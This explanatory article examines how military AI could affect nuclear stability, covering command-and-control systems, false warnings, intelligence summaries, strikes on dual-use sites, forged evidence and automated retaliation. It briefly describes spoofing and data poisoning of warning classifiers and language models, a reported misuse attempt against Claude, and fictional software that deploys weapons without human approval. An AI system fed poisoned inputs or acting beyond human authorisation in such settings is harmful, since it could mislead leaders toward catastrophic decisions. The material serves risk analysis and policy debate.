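# Military AI and nuclear stability: why failures are hard to foresee when adversaries adapt

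## What is nuclear stability, and where is AI already used around it?

Strategic stability, often called nuclear stability, is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Nine states have nuclear weapons. For most of the Cold War, the concern was stability between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), which signed treaties that capped their long-range forces. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers" and expresses doubt that the old two-power model of arms control will fit them. In recent years, militaries have also begun using AI for intelligence,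 planning and targeting, and lately for some work on nuclear forces.

Specialists distinguish several kinds of nuclear stability. First-strike stability exists when neither side would come out better by attacking first, given the weapons each has and where it keeps them. Crisis stability also depends on how people act when forces are on alert, signals are misread and time is short. Two states can frighten each other into attacking even when their arsenals offer no reward for striking first. Arms-race stability concerns a period of years, and exists when neither side sees a need to build more weapons to keep its deterrent credible. Arms-race stability is currently weak. *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), a statement to the US Senate by the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, describes China as on course to have at least 1,000 operational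 warheads by the end of the decade. According to Perry World House, American worry about that build-up helped block an extension of the treaty with Russia.

### Why exposed forces invite a first strike

Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce, an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces meant to prevent or limit retaliation, threatens that ability. A state that fears counterforce can hide its weapons, move them, or bury them. It can also adopt launch on warning, a policy of launching when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This lets missiles in fixed silos escape destruction, but a sensor error could start a nuclear war, and there is little time to catch one because a missile can cross between continents in about half an hour.

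A small example with invented numbers shows how fear for one's own forces creates pressure to fire. Two rivals each have 100 single-warhead missiles, and each leader considers only how many warheads would land at home. A surprise attack by the rival would land all 100. Suppose first that both sides hide their missiles so well that a surprise attack destroys only 5, and the victim fires back the other 95. Let p be a leader's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack. If the leader waits, an average of 100p warheads land at home. If the leader strikes first, 95 do, so striking first looks better only if p is above 95%.

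If both sides now get sensors that let them find and destroy 90 of the other's missiles, the side that strikes first faces retaliation from only 10 warheads, and the break-even point falls from 95% to 10%. A level of suspicion that both leaders could previously tolerate now justifies an attack, even though neither has become more aggressive. Each also knows that the other can make the same calculation, which gives each a reason to raise p, its estimate of the chance that the other will attack.

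This calculation is crude. A leader who finds ten nuclear explosions as unbearable as a hundred gains nothing by shooting first unless the rival's attack is certain, which is the main argument that even a small surviving force deters. Even so, states work hard to hide their forces, chiefly in submarines and on mobile launchers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) ranks AI that could reliably track such forces among the most destabilising prospects. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, the programme that brought AI into Pentagon image analysis.

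### Nuclear command, control and communications

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear forces receive warnings and orders through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises sensors, links, procedures and people. It includes warning radars, the officers who interpret their readings and the radios that reach submarines. American doctrine distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, for which NC3 provides the means.

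Shanahan lists five functions of NC2, and they show how much happens before anyone decides anything:

- Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear forces.
- Planning produces and revises the options for using them.
- Situation monitoring collects and assesses information on forces, possible targets and world events.
- Decision-making is the review and consultation over whether to use nuclear weapons.
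- Force direction carries out the decision, including a decision to stop.

In a launch-on-warning case, these functions all take place within minutes. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket and radars track it. Officers judge whether the readings agree and whether they show a real attack. They brief the president, who confers with advisers and decides whether to launch, and crews check that any order is authentic before acting on it. Shanahan points out that leaders in other crises may have days or weeks, and then slower intelligence and planning matter more than radar.

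The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Davis told the Senate that the systems the president relies on use Cold War-era architecture, and described a replacement programme with new low-frequency receivers, a digital network that does not depend on satellites, and a single real-time tool in place of several older mission-planning systems. Much of the existing equipment predates modern machine learning by decades, so AI can enter these systems as they are modernised.

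All of it has to meet a double requirement that specialists call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. These requirements conflict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a launch officer fails to act on a valid order once in 100 times and would act on a false one once in 1,000. If two officers must both turn a key, and they err independently, the chance of a wrongful launch falls to one in a million, but the chance of missing a valid order roughly doubles, to 2%. If either officer can launch alone, the chance of a missed order falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of a wrongful launch doubles to about one in 500. Neither two-officer rule improves both numbers. If there are three officers and any two must turn their keys, the chance of a missed order falls to about three in 10,000 and that of a wrongful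 launch to about three in a million. But this gain depends on the officers erring independently, which they don't do if they all read the same false warning. Extra keys do little to protect against bad information, and AI is attractive here largely because it might provide better information.

### The kinds of AI, and how they go wrong

Software that classifies sensor data has the longest history in this field. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes a program that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The program estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, so that operators can drop false tracks and attend to the rest. Other software of this kind could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles,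 or check sensor readings for signs of a broken instrument. Removing false tracks serves the "never" side of the always/never conflict, but a filter that mistakenly removes a real missile's track defeats the "always" side.

Language models summarise reports, answer questions about them and recommend courses of action. This makes them a form of decision support, which is software that summarises, predicts or recommends while a person decides. Their errors are harder to count than those of a classifier, which engineers can score on past launches. A summary can mislead by leaving out an analyst's doubt or by joining two facts that no source connects. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have become far more capable since then, which weakens the complaint about brittleness more than the one about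 opacity.

Agents are models that use tools to carry out a series of steps, such as searching a database, running code and sending the result onward, with little or no human action in between. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on one meant for military commanders. Unlike a model that only writes summaries, an agent may have acted on its mistake before a person checks it.

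A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can produce a harmful result. For example, a chip in a radar processor may be faulty, or a classifier may mistake sunlight on cloud for a rocket plume. Some failures happen by chance, while an opponent causes others deliberately. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or model false inputs so that it reports something untrue, for instance by lighting a heat source that resembles a launch or planting a forged message where a language model will read it. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or relies on. Someone who slipped mislabelled records into an archive of missile signatures could teach a classifier to overlook one type of missile. Spoofing happens while the system is in use, whereas poisoning may happen years earlier. If engineers draw their test cases from the same archive, the corrupted model will pass their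 tests.

### AI in the war on Iran

The largest public record of military AI in 2026 comes from a conventional war. On 28 February the United States and Israel began the campaign that Davis calls Operation Epic Fury. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Newsweek analysis, recounts that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. After a month they had struck 13,000. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post for the first-day figure and for the view that AI partly explains it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command for the region, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react."

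These numbers measure pace, but they don't separate the targets that software proposed from those it only displayed to analysts who had found them by other means. The US military apparently also used language models. *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), an agency story in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, cites a senior Pentagon official as saying that the military used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in the strikes. An Iran-linked user also tried to target US naval forces with the help of the model Claude, according to a September disclosure by its American maker, Anthropic, reported in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

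On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Agahi reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Former officials told O'Connor that across the campaign as a whole the systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. If so, a search for malfunctions would miss much of the problem.

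The war with Iran is relevant to nuclear stability even though it did not test AI in a nuclear crisis, since Iran has no nuclear weapons. The B-2 and B-52 bombers that flew in the campaign are also nuclear bombers, as Davis's account of the fleet shows, so a nuclear-armed opponent would have to guess what they were carrying. Staffs would also take habits formed in conventional war into a nuclear crisis, including how far they trust a recommended target.

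### How far AI has come into the nuclear enterprise

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in the defence journal War on the Rocks, that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, warned that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. Both assessments can be right, because the first ranks the department's priorities and the second traces where the technology is appearing. The nuclear enterprise is also much wider than nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), since it includes warheads, missiles, maintenance and the intelligence that supports them all.

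Scharre and Depp name one use of AI inside NC3 itself, which is cybersecurity. Such software typically watches a network for signs of intrusion. It has no part in judging whether a nuclear attack is under way, but a tool that can block suspicious traffic could mistakenly cut a link that has to work. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. That statement now needs an exception for cybersecurity at least, and it already fit awkwardly with a remark quoted in his own article. Six months earlier, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order, had told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority.

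More is happening in the systems that feed NC3. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for proposals by 24 September 2026 for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The system would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The system would send one output to human operators and another directly to automated command-and-control software, and its alerts must work with or without an analyst in the process. DIU also wants each result to carry a confidence score and a record of its origins, which is a sensible precaution against the errors described above. So far DIU has only requested a product, and fielding may be years off. The notice does not mention NC3, but nuclear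 warnings consist of information about missile threats.

The Air Force also wants AI to help maintain its Minuteman III missiles, whose records are scattered over 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. A maintenance mistake could leave a missile out of service, but it would not persuade anyone that an attack had begun.

How an AI system can affect a leader's beliefs matters more than whether it is inside or outside NC3. Shanahan warns that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. For example, a language model might summarise intercepted messages for a regional headquarters, where an analyst uses the summary in an assessment that a planner elsewhere then quotes in a briefing on nuclear options. By then, nothing in the text would show that AI was involved, and an inspection of the NC3 systems would find no language model.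 The rule that governments find easiest to endorse, that no algorithm may launch a weapon, would not cover this case, and Perry World House notes that they have yet to make even that a formal commitment.

The public record on Russia and China is thin. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by the head of that advocacy group, asserts that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to put AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. It names no Russian or Chinese system, so it is weak evidence of deployment. Because neither state publishes the design of its nuclear command, the lack of named systems is also weak evidence of restraint. Shanahan adds that the line between nuclear and ordinary military networks is even more blurred in some other nuclear-armed states than in the United States, which would make the introduction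 of AI harder to notice from outside and perhaps from inside.

Much about American use is also secret. Outsiders do not know what the cybersecurity tools in NC3 are allowed to do, whether the output of platforms like Maven reaches the officers who assess nuclear warnings, or how any of this software performs in classified tests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that even governments have only a limited grasp of the risks, because the engineers who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many of the people who run nuclear forces do not understand the models.

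## By what routes could military AI make nuclear war more likely?

Specialists discuss at least six routes from military AI to nuclear war. In five of them, people still decide whether to fire, but AI has changed what they believe, how much time they have or what has just happened to their forces. In the sixth, a state deliberately gives a machine part of the launch decision. No nuclear war has started by any of these routes, so the case for each depends on whether its steps are plausible. Films and headlines tend to picture a machine that launches missiles by itself. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the idea of handing a chatbot the launch codes "a misleading caricature of the issue", and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that a fixation on it has crowded out more realistic threats.

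### A false warning

Software that recognises missile attacks has to learn from examples, and nobody has a large collection of real nuclear attacks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that engineers would have to train it on simulated data. A simulation contains only the attacks and background conditions its designers thought to include. When the sensors pick up something else, such as an unfamiliar kind of space launch, the software may match it to the most similar training example and report an attack with high confidence. The officers on watch pass the report upward, and a leader with a launch-on-warning policy has minutes to decide whether to launch.

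More sensors would not necessarily help. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer in the American nuclear command system, which set off a false alarm. Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies every reading that an attack would. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to find the error. Software trained on simulations might be especially prone to this mistake, because it has learned to recognise simulated attacks.

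How far officers should believe an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a hypothetical system checks its sensors once a minute, never misses a real attack and wrongly reports an attack in one of every million checks. It gives a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, only about one alarm in 500 is genuine, and officers do well to doubt it. In a crisis where the chance of an attack that day is 5%, an alarm from the same system is about 97% likely to be genuine. But this assumes that the error rate has not changed, and in a crisis both sides do things that no simulation included. If false alarms become a hundred times as frequent, the 97% falls to about 26%, and the leader would not know which figure applied.

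The usual reply is that better software could make false warnings less dangerous. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, notes that recognizing a launch sooner would give leaders back some of the time they have lost to faster missiles. He also asks why a military would fully automate its warning system. Armed forces test their equipment strictly and dislike losing control of it, and the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decision.

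Extra time helps only if officers can use it to check the alarm against a source other than the system that raised it. Three more minutes in front of the same combined picture would not have revealed that the 1979 warning came from a training tape. A promise to keep a human in the loop is also weaker than it sounds because, as Lin observes, a fully automated chain from the satellites to a high-confidence recommendation on the leader's desk would technically satisfy it.

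This danger is still mostly in the future. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, citing the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that AI in nuclear command is thought to be limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring. But *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI study, describes pressure towards wider use. A state that fears missing a stealthy attack has a reason to adopt AI quickly, even if the software is immature and raises more false alarms.

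### Faster conventional war

AI can also affect nuclear decisions even when it has no nuclear role. Militaries want it partly to plan and strike faster than an opponent can respond, which Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, called operating at "machine speed". A nuclear-armed state that had watched American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in a day might fear losing its command posts before its leader could make a reasoned decision.

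Such a state could prepare for that in peacetime by adopting launch on warning or by pre-delegating, which means authorising lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Either policy makes retaliation more certain but removes a check against a mistaken launch. The state would face the added risk every day, including in crises where nobody was attacking at machine speed.

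Horowitz also gives a counterargument. War plans that involve nuclear weapons generally start from a conventional war that is going badly, so planners have already allowed for stress and short deadlines. Even a rapid conventional defeat need not stop a country from retaliating with nuclear weapons. He concedes that this counterargument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a purely conventional attack could then damage both. How fast planners expected defeat to come also matters, because a procedure that works if the front collapses in two weeks may not work if the command network fails in an afternoon.

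Evidence for this route comes mostly from fictional scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) imagines a "flash war" in 2030 that begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. Chinese software classifies the collision as a provocation and recommends sending drones and mobilising missile defences. Taiwanese software classifies those moves as aggression and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. Within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange. The story shows how the steps might connect, but Johnson chose every one of them. It assumes that governments have let software deploy weapons without human approval, and it doesn't explain how a war with Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, becomes a nuclear exchange.

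The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows the time pressure, though AI was not its main cause. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. The adviser had reason to stress the danger, but if the figure is roughly right, the missile's speed and the short distance are enough to explain it. If Pakistan did turn to AI, a person would have hardly any time to check a system that must give an answer in 30 seconds.

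### Errors in ordinary intelligence tools

Shanahan worries that leaders may not know when AI used in everyday intelligence work has shaped what they read. He considers this arguably a more immediate concern than the use of AI in NC3 itself. His September 2025 article also describes how a small mistake in one system could spread to others that use its output, with consequences at the top that are out of proportion to the original fault.

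Suppose a language model summarises intercepted messages and leaves out an analyst's doubt about whether a rival is fuelling its missiles. Three offices read the summary and each writes an assessment, so a presidential adviser sees three reports that agree. If each report had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in 1,000. Because they share a source, it is close to one in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: a single cause defeats several safeguards that were thought to be independent. The president then thinks an attack is more likely and is more tempted to strike first, although no nuclear system has malfunctioned.

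When many offices use the same language model, they may all make the same mistake at once, whereas analysts working separately would tend to make different ones. A shared model could therefore raise the chance that every report reaching a leader is wrong in the same way, even if it makes fewer errors in total. A good model may well be wrong less often than the person it replaces, and Horowitz notes that tired or badly trained people make fatal errors that algorithms might prevent. Analysts also copied each other's mistakes long before language models existed, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those of earlier times.

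Nobody has published a case in which such an error reached nuclear advice, and the route would be hard to detect from outside. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would take little effort and would help an adviser notice that three reports share a source. But it would fail if the label on the AI's contribution had been dropped several documents earlier, which is the situation that worries him most. He also wants studies that trace how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, but warns that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

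### Strikes on systems that serve both kinds of force

Some satellites, bases and command posts support both conventional and nuclear forces. Lin imagines a future AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on the satellites that guide an opponent's conventional weapons. If those satellites also support the opponent's nuclear forces, the opponent could see their loss as preparation for a counterforce attack. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately without knowing that the other will consider the act escalatory. It could happen even if neither side used AI in its nuclear command.

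A September 2026 editorial from the Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and prompt nuclear retaliation. It says India "launched such an attack" on Pakistan in 2025 but gives no source. The evidence is much better for its claim about what India hit than for its claim about the part AI played.

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* dates the conflict between India and Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025, after a terrorist attack on 22 April, and warns that much false information surrounds it. SIPRI's 2026 report, as quoted in Inshorts' *India hit sites linked to Pakistani nuclear programme during Op Sindoor*, concludes that India struck air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles". The most alarming target was the Nur Khan air base near Pakistan's capital. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld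 places the base just over a mile from the military-run body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, and cites a senior Indian officer as saying that India had hit an operations command centre at the base.

Sources disagree on whether India also struck the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is believed to have a nuclear facility. Bhat (2025), in *Didn't hit Pakistan nuclear site, struck terror infra decisively*, reports that Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, the Indian Air Force's head of air operations, flatly denied it. The outlet IMR Media cites amateur and commercial analysts who say satellite images show blast scars in the hills. India had reason to deny such a strike whether or not it took place, and blast scars would not show what India was aiming at.

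The evidence for the claim about AI is much weaker. Su and colleagues write that the BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is an article from a think tank in Pakistan, one of the two parties to the conflict. Even if the article is right, such software steers a missile towards a target that officers have chosen. None of these accounts shows that AI selected Nur Khan or any other base. The Arms Control Association therefore has good grounds for saying that India hit sites connected with Pakistan's nuclear forces, but it has not shown that AI planned the attack and autonomous weapons carried it out.

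The episode still shows how a conventional strike could raise the risk of nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* notes that Pakistan's doctrine allows nuclear use in response to non-nuclear military threats. The political scientist Christopher Clary told Reuters the strike on Nur Khan may have looked more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's foreign minister said the strike left his country no option but to retaliate.

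Pakistan, however, retaliated with conventional weapons. Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* quotes SIPRI's judgement that both sides deliberately kept the fighting below the nuclear level. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* goes further and finds that no crisis between the two countries, including this one, involved signals truly meant to show preparations for nuclear use. So a state can lose dual-purpose sites without resorting to nuclear weapons, at least when its leaders want to avoid nuclear use and have time to see what has happened. AI could weaken both conditions if it lets an attacker hit many such sites within hours, or if a targeting tool ranks a command post by its conventional value and nobody has entered the post's nuclear role in the database.

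### Forged evidence from a third party

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two nuclear-armed powers into fighting each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) traces the idea to a Cold War fear that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. An instigator who can stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation from either side, so ordinary deterrence does not apply.

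The Cold War version of this scenario generally required the instigator to have a nuclear weapon, but Johnson argues that forged information might be enough. A group could release fabricated audio of one state's leader ordering an attack, flood social media with matching false reports, and time both for a moment when the two states were already afraid of each other. A more capable group might interfere with early-warning satellites or radars. Johnson thinks this is beyond most non-state actors but expects AI to make it easier. A deceived state would see what looked like preparations for war and put its own forces on alert, giving the other state a real reason for alarm.

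His main example did not involve AI. In 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. A crude forgery can therefore draw a public nuclear threat from a senior minister. Such a threat is still far from war, and nothing suggests that the minister's message affected Pakistan's nuclear forces.

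During the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated stories of victories and captured territory, according to an account of a SIPRI paper in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. According to the paper, this "could easily have spiralled" into a longer war with a possible nuclear confrontation. ThePrint quotes SIPRI's Matt Korda blaming the risk of a nuclear crisis on the combination of strikes on nuclear-related sites and "third-party disinformation".

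These warnings are in tension with SIPRI's other finding, that both governments took care to keep the war conventional. The forgeries plainly misled television audiences, but to cause a nuclear war they would have to mislead people who have their own satellites, intercepts and direct lines to the other side, or frighten them into acting before they checked. Much of the material was also ordinary war propaganda promoting one country's cause against the other, not an outsider's attempt to start a war. Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has happened. This route looks most dangerous in combination with others. Leaders who had just lost a command post and had minutes to respond would struggle to check whether a recording was real, and they might also dismiss a genuine message from the rival offering to stop.

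### Automated retaliation as a threat

The Soviet Union came closest to giving a machine part of the launch decision. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

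Specialists dispute how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. Horowitz, following most accounts, describes a system that would query the General Staff and, if it got no response, pass authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to spread the launch order. The dispute matters because an official in a bunker who still had to decide could refuse, while rockets that broadcast an order on their own would leave people with little to do except obey. Schwartz and Horowitz think some form of the system, which used fixed rules and no machine learning, may still be active.

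Perimeter could have reduced the risk of a leader launching on a false warning. A leader who trusts such a system can wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls it "fundamentally *defensive*", and the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have urged the United States to build its own version. The benefit disappears if the system wrongly detects an attack.

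Automation could also help an aggressor. A state that threatens nuclear war to gain territory has trouble being believed, since carrying out the threat against another nuclear power would invite its own destruction. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could make a nuclear threat credible in the same way, because a computer executes its instructions even when the result is suicidal. The threat could work even if the opponent only suspects that the system is running.

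Survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Respondents read that in 2030, some years after the end of the war in Ukraine, Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin still decides whether to launch, while in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and the automated version also states that the system is on.

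Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how strongly they would support crossing it. The only difference between the two public samples was that the first read an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this statement for the second sample because it might have exaggerated the effect. They showed each member of parliament both scenarios, in random order, to get more information from a small group.

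| Sample | Expected Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing it | Expected accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% without automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but the difference could easily be chance | Higher |
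| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

If automation made no difference, a gap at least as large as the parliamentarians' 9-point drop in support would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of an effect, but it doesn't fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to make people back down by making the threat more believable, but the parliamentarians backed down without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine gave them a better excuse to retreat. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The results for the public had the opposite weakness, since belief in the threat rose in both samples but willingness to back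 down rose clearly in only one.

Even in the first sample, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version, so the automated threat was far from decisive. The experiment also removed what would be the hardest problem for a state making such a threat, which is convincing its opponent that the system is on. Respondents knew this from their own intelligence services. In a real crisis, the easiest course would be to lie about having turned the system on, and the opponent would know that. Answers to a questionnaire about Estonia may also be a poor guide to what a British cabinet would do in a war.

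The results concern only the target of the threat. Horowitz notes elsewhere that leaders usually avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, which is a strong reason not to build such a machine. China, France, Britain and the United States have each made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. If a state did build such a machine, any false warning of the kind described earlier could trigger a launch, with no officer able to question it.

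### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz links a state's willingness to accept these dangers to its confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that is confident it could retaliate after any attack gains little from a fast but unreliable AI system, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first hour might accept the system because it thinks the alternative is worse. On this view, American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions because they trust their existing forces, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation.

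If this is right, the most dangerous uses of AI would appear first in the states that feel least secure. One state's progress could also push another to take risks, since AI that tracked submarines and mobile missiles would undermine the other state's confidence that these weapons would survive an attack, and that confidence now makes caution easy. Horowitz adds that autocrats may be more willing to automate, because they distrust their own soldiers and an algorithm cannot refuse an order.

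Russia does not fit the theory neatly. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose state of development is disputed. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a different cause from doubt about retaliation, and allowing either cause makes the theory harder to disprove.

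He combines this with a curve that describes how trust in a technology changes over time. At first people overestimate how well it works, so they deploy it too early and check it too little. Horowitz expects AI to do the most harm to strategic stability at this stage. Accidents and disappointment then lower their trust while the technology continues to improve, until they underestimate it. His example is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better rifles that were already available. In nuclear warning, too little trust might mean refusing a tool that would have exposed a false alarm. With experience, people come to judge the technology's performance accurately.

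On this curve, optimists and pessimists could both be right, each about a different period. Its last stage is doubtful for nuclear forces. Officers can learn from false alarms, but they have no real attacks to show them how often the software would miss one. Developers also replace AI models quickly, so the level of trust that users develop in one version may not suit the next. Horowitz presents the curve as notional and notes that slightly too much distrust of a system that reports missile attacks might be useful.

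He also acknowledges that so few militaries have brought AI into nuclear work that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about its effect on strategic stability. Researchers could eventually test his theory's prediction by comparing which states automate and how secure their forces are. For now, the theory is an argument about incentives, supported by studies of overconfidence in business, aviation and other fields.

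### Costs and benefits of particular uses

Lin objects to asking whether AI in general makes nuclear war more likely. AI is a way of programming computers, he argues, and nuclear forces use computers for everything from word processing to warning, so the answer has to depend on the particular use. He considers a use less risky when it meets more of the following conditions:

- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
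- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There are known right answers against which to test it.
- The rest of the system can work without it.
- Something independent can limit the damage if it fails.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these, but software that judges within minutes whether an attack has begun meets few, since a mistake could be catastrophic and there are almost no real attacks to test it on. Lin also sees uses that could strengthen human control. AI might flag signs of trouble among people with access to nuclear weapons so that a person can review them, or use someone's gait to help confirm their identity when they enter a restricted site.

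A state's nuclear posture, meaning its forces and its plans for using them, also affects how dangerous an error in its warning software is. If a country gave up its silo-based missiles, it would no longer have to launch them on warning to save them, and the same error would be much less dangerous. Much of the debate treats the software as the only thing a government could change.

A use of AI could meet five of the six conditions and still be unacceptable because of the consequences of failure. Lin says the conditions have no common scale, so the number met is a rough guide and cannot show how much of one kind of safety is worth giving up for another. The conditions also apply only to a state's own choices. They do not protect Pakistan from an Indian targeting system, or either country from a forger elsewhere. Lin doubts that treaties could fill this gap. Satellites could count missile silos,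 but even an inspector standing beside a computer could not tell what it was for without seeing the code it was running, and a determined government could disguise that code.

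## What changes when an opponent chooses the failure instead of chance?

In 1979, a training tape accidentally set off a false alarm in the American warning system. An adaptive adversary, meaning an opponent who studies a system and its defences and chooses actions accordingly, could learn what would fool such a system and pick a moment when officers were likely to believe the false alarm.

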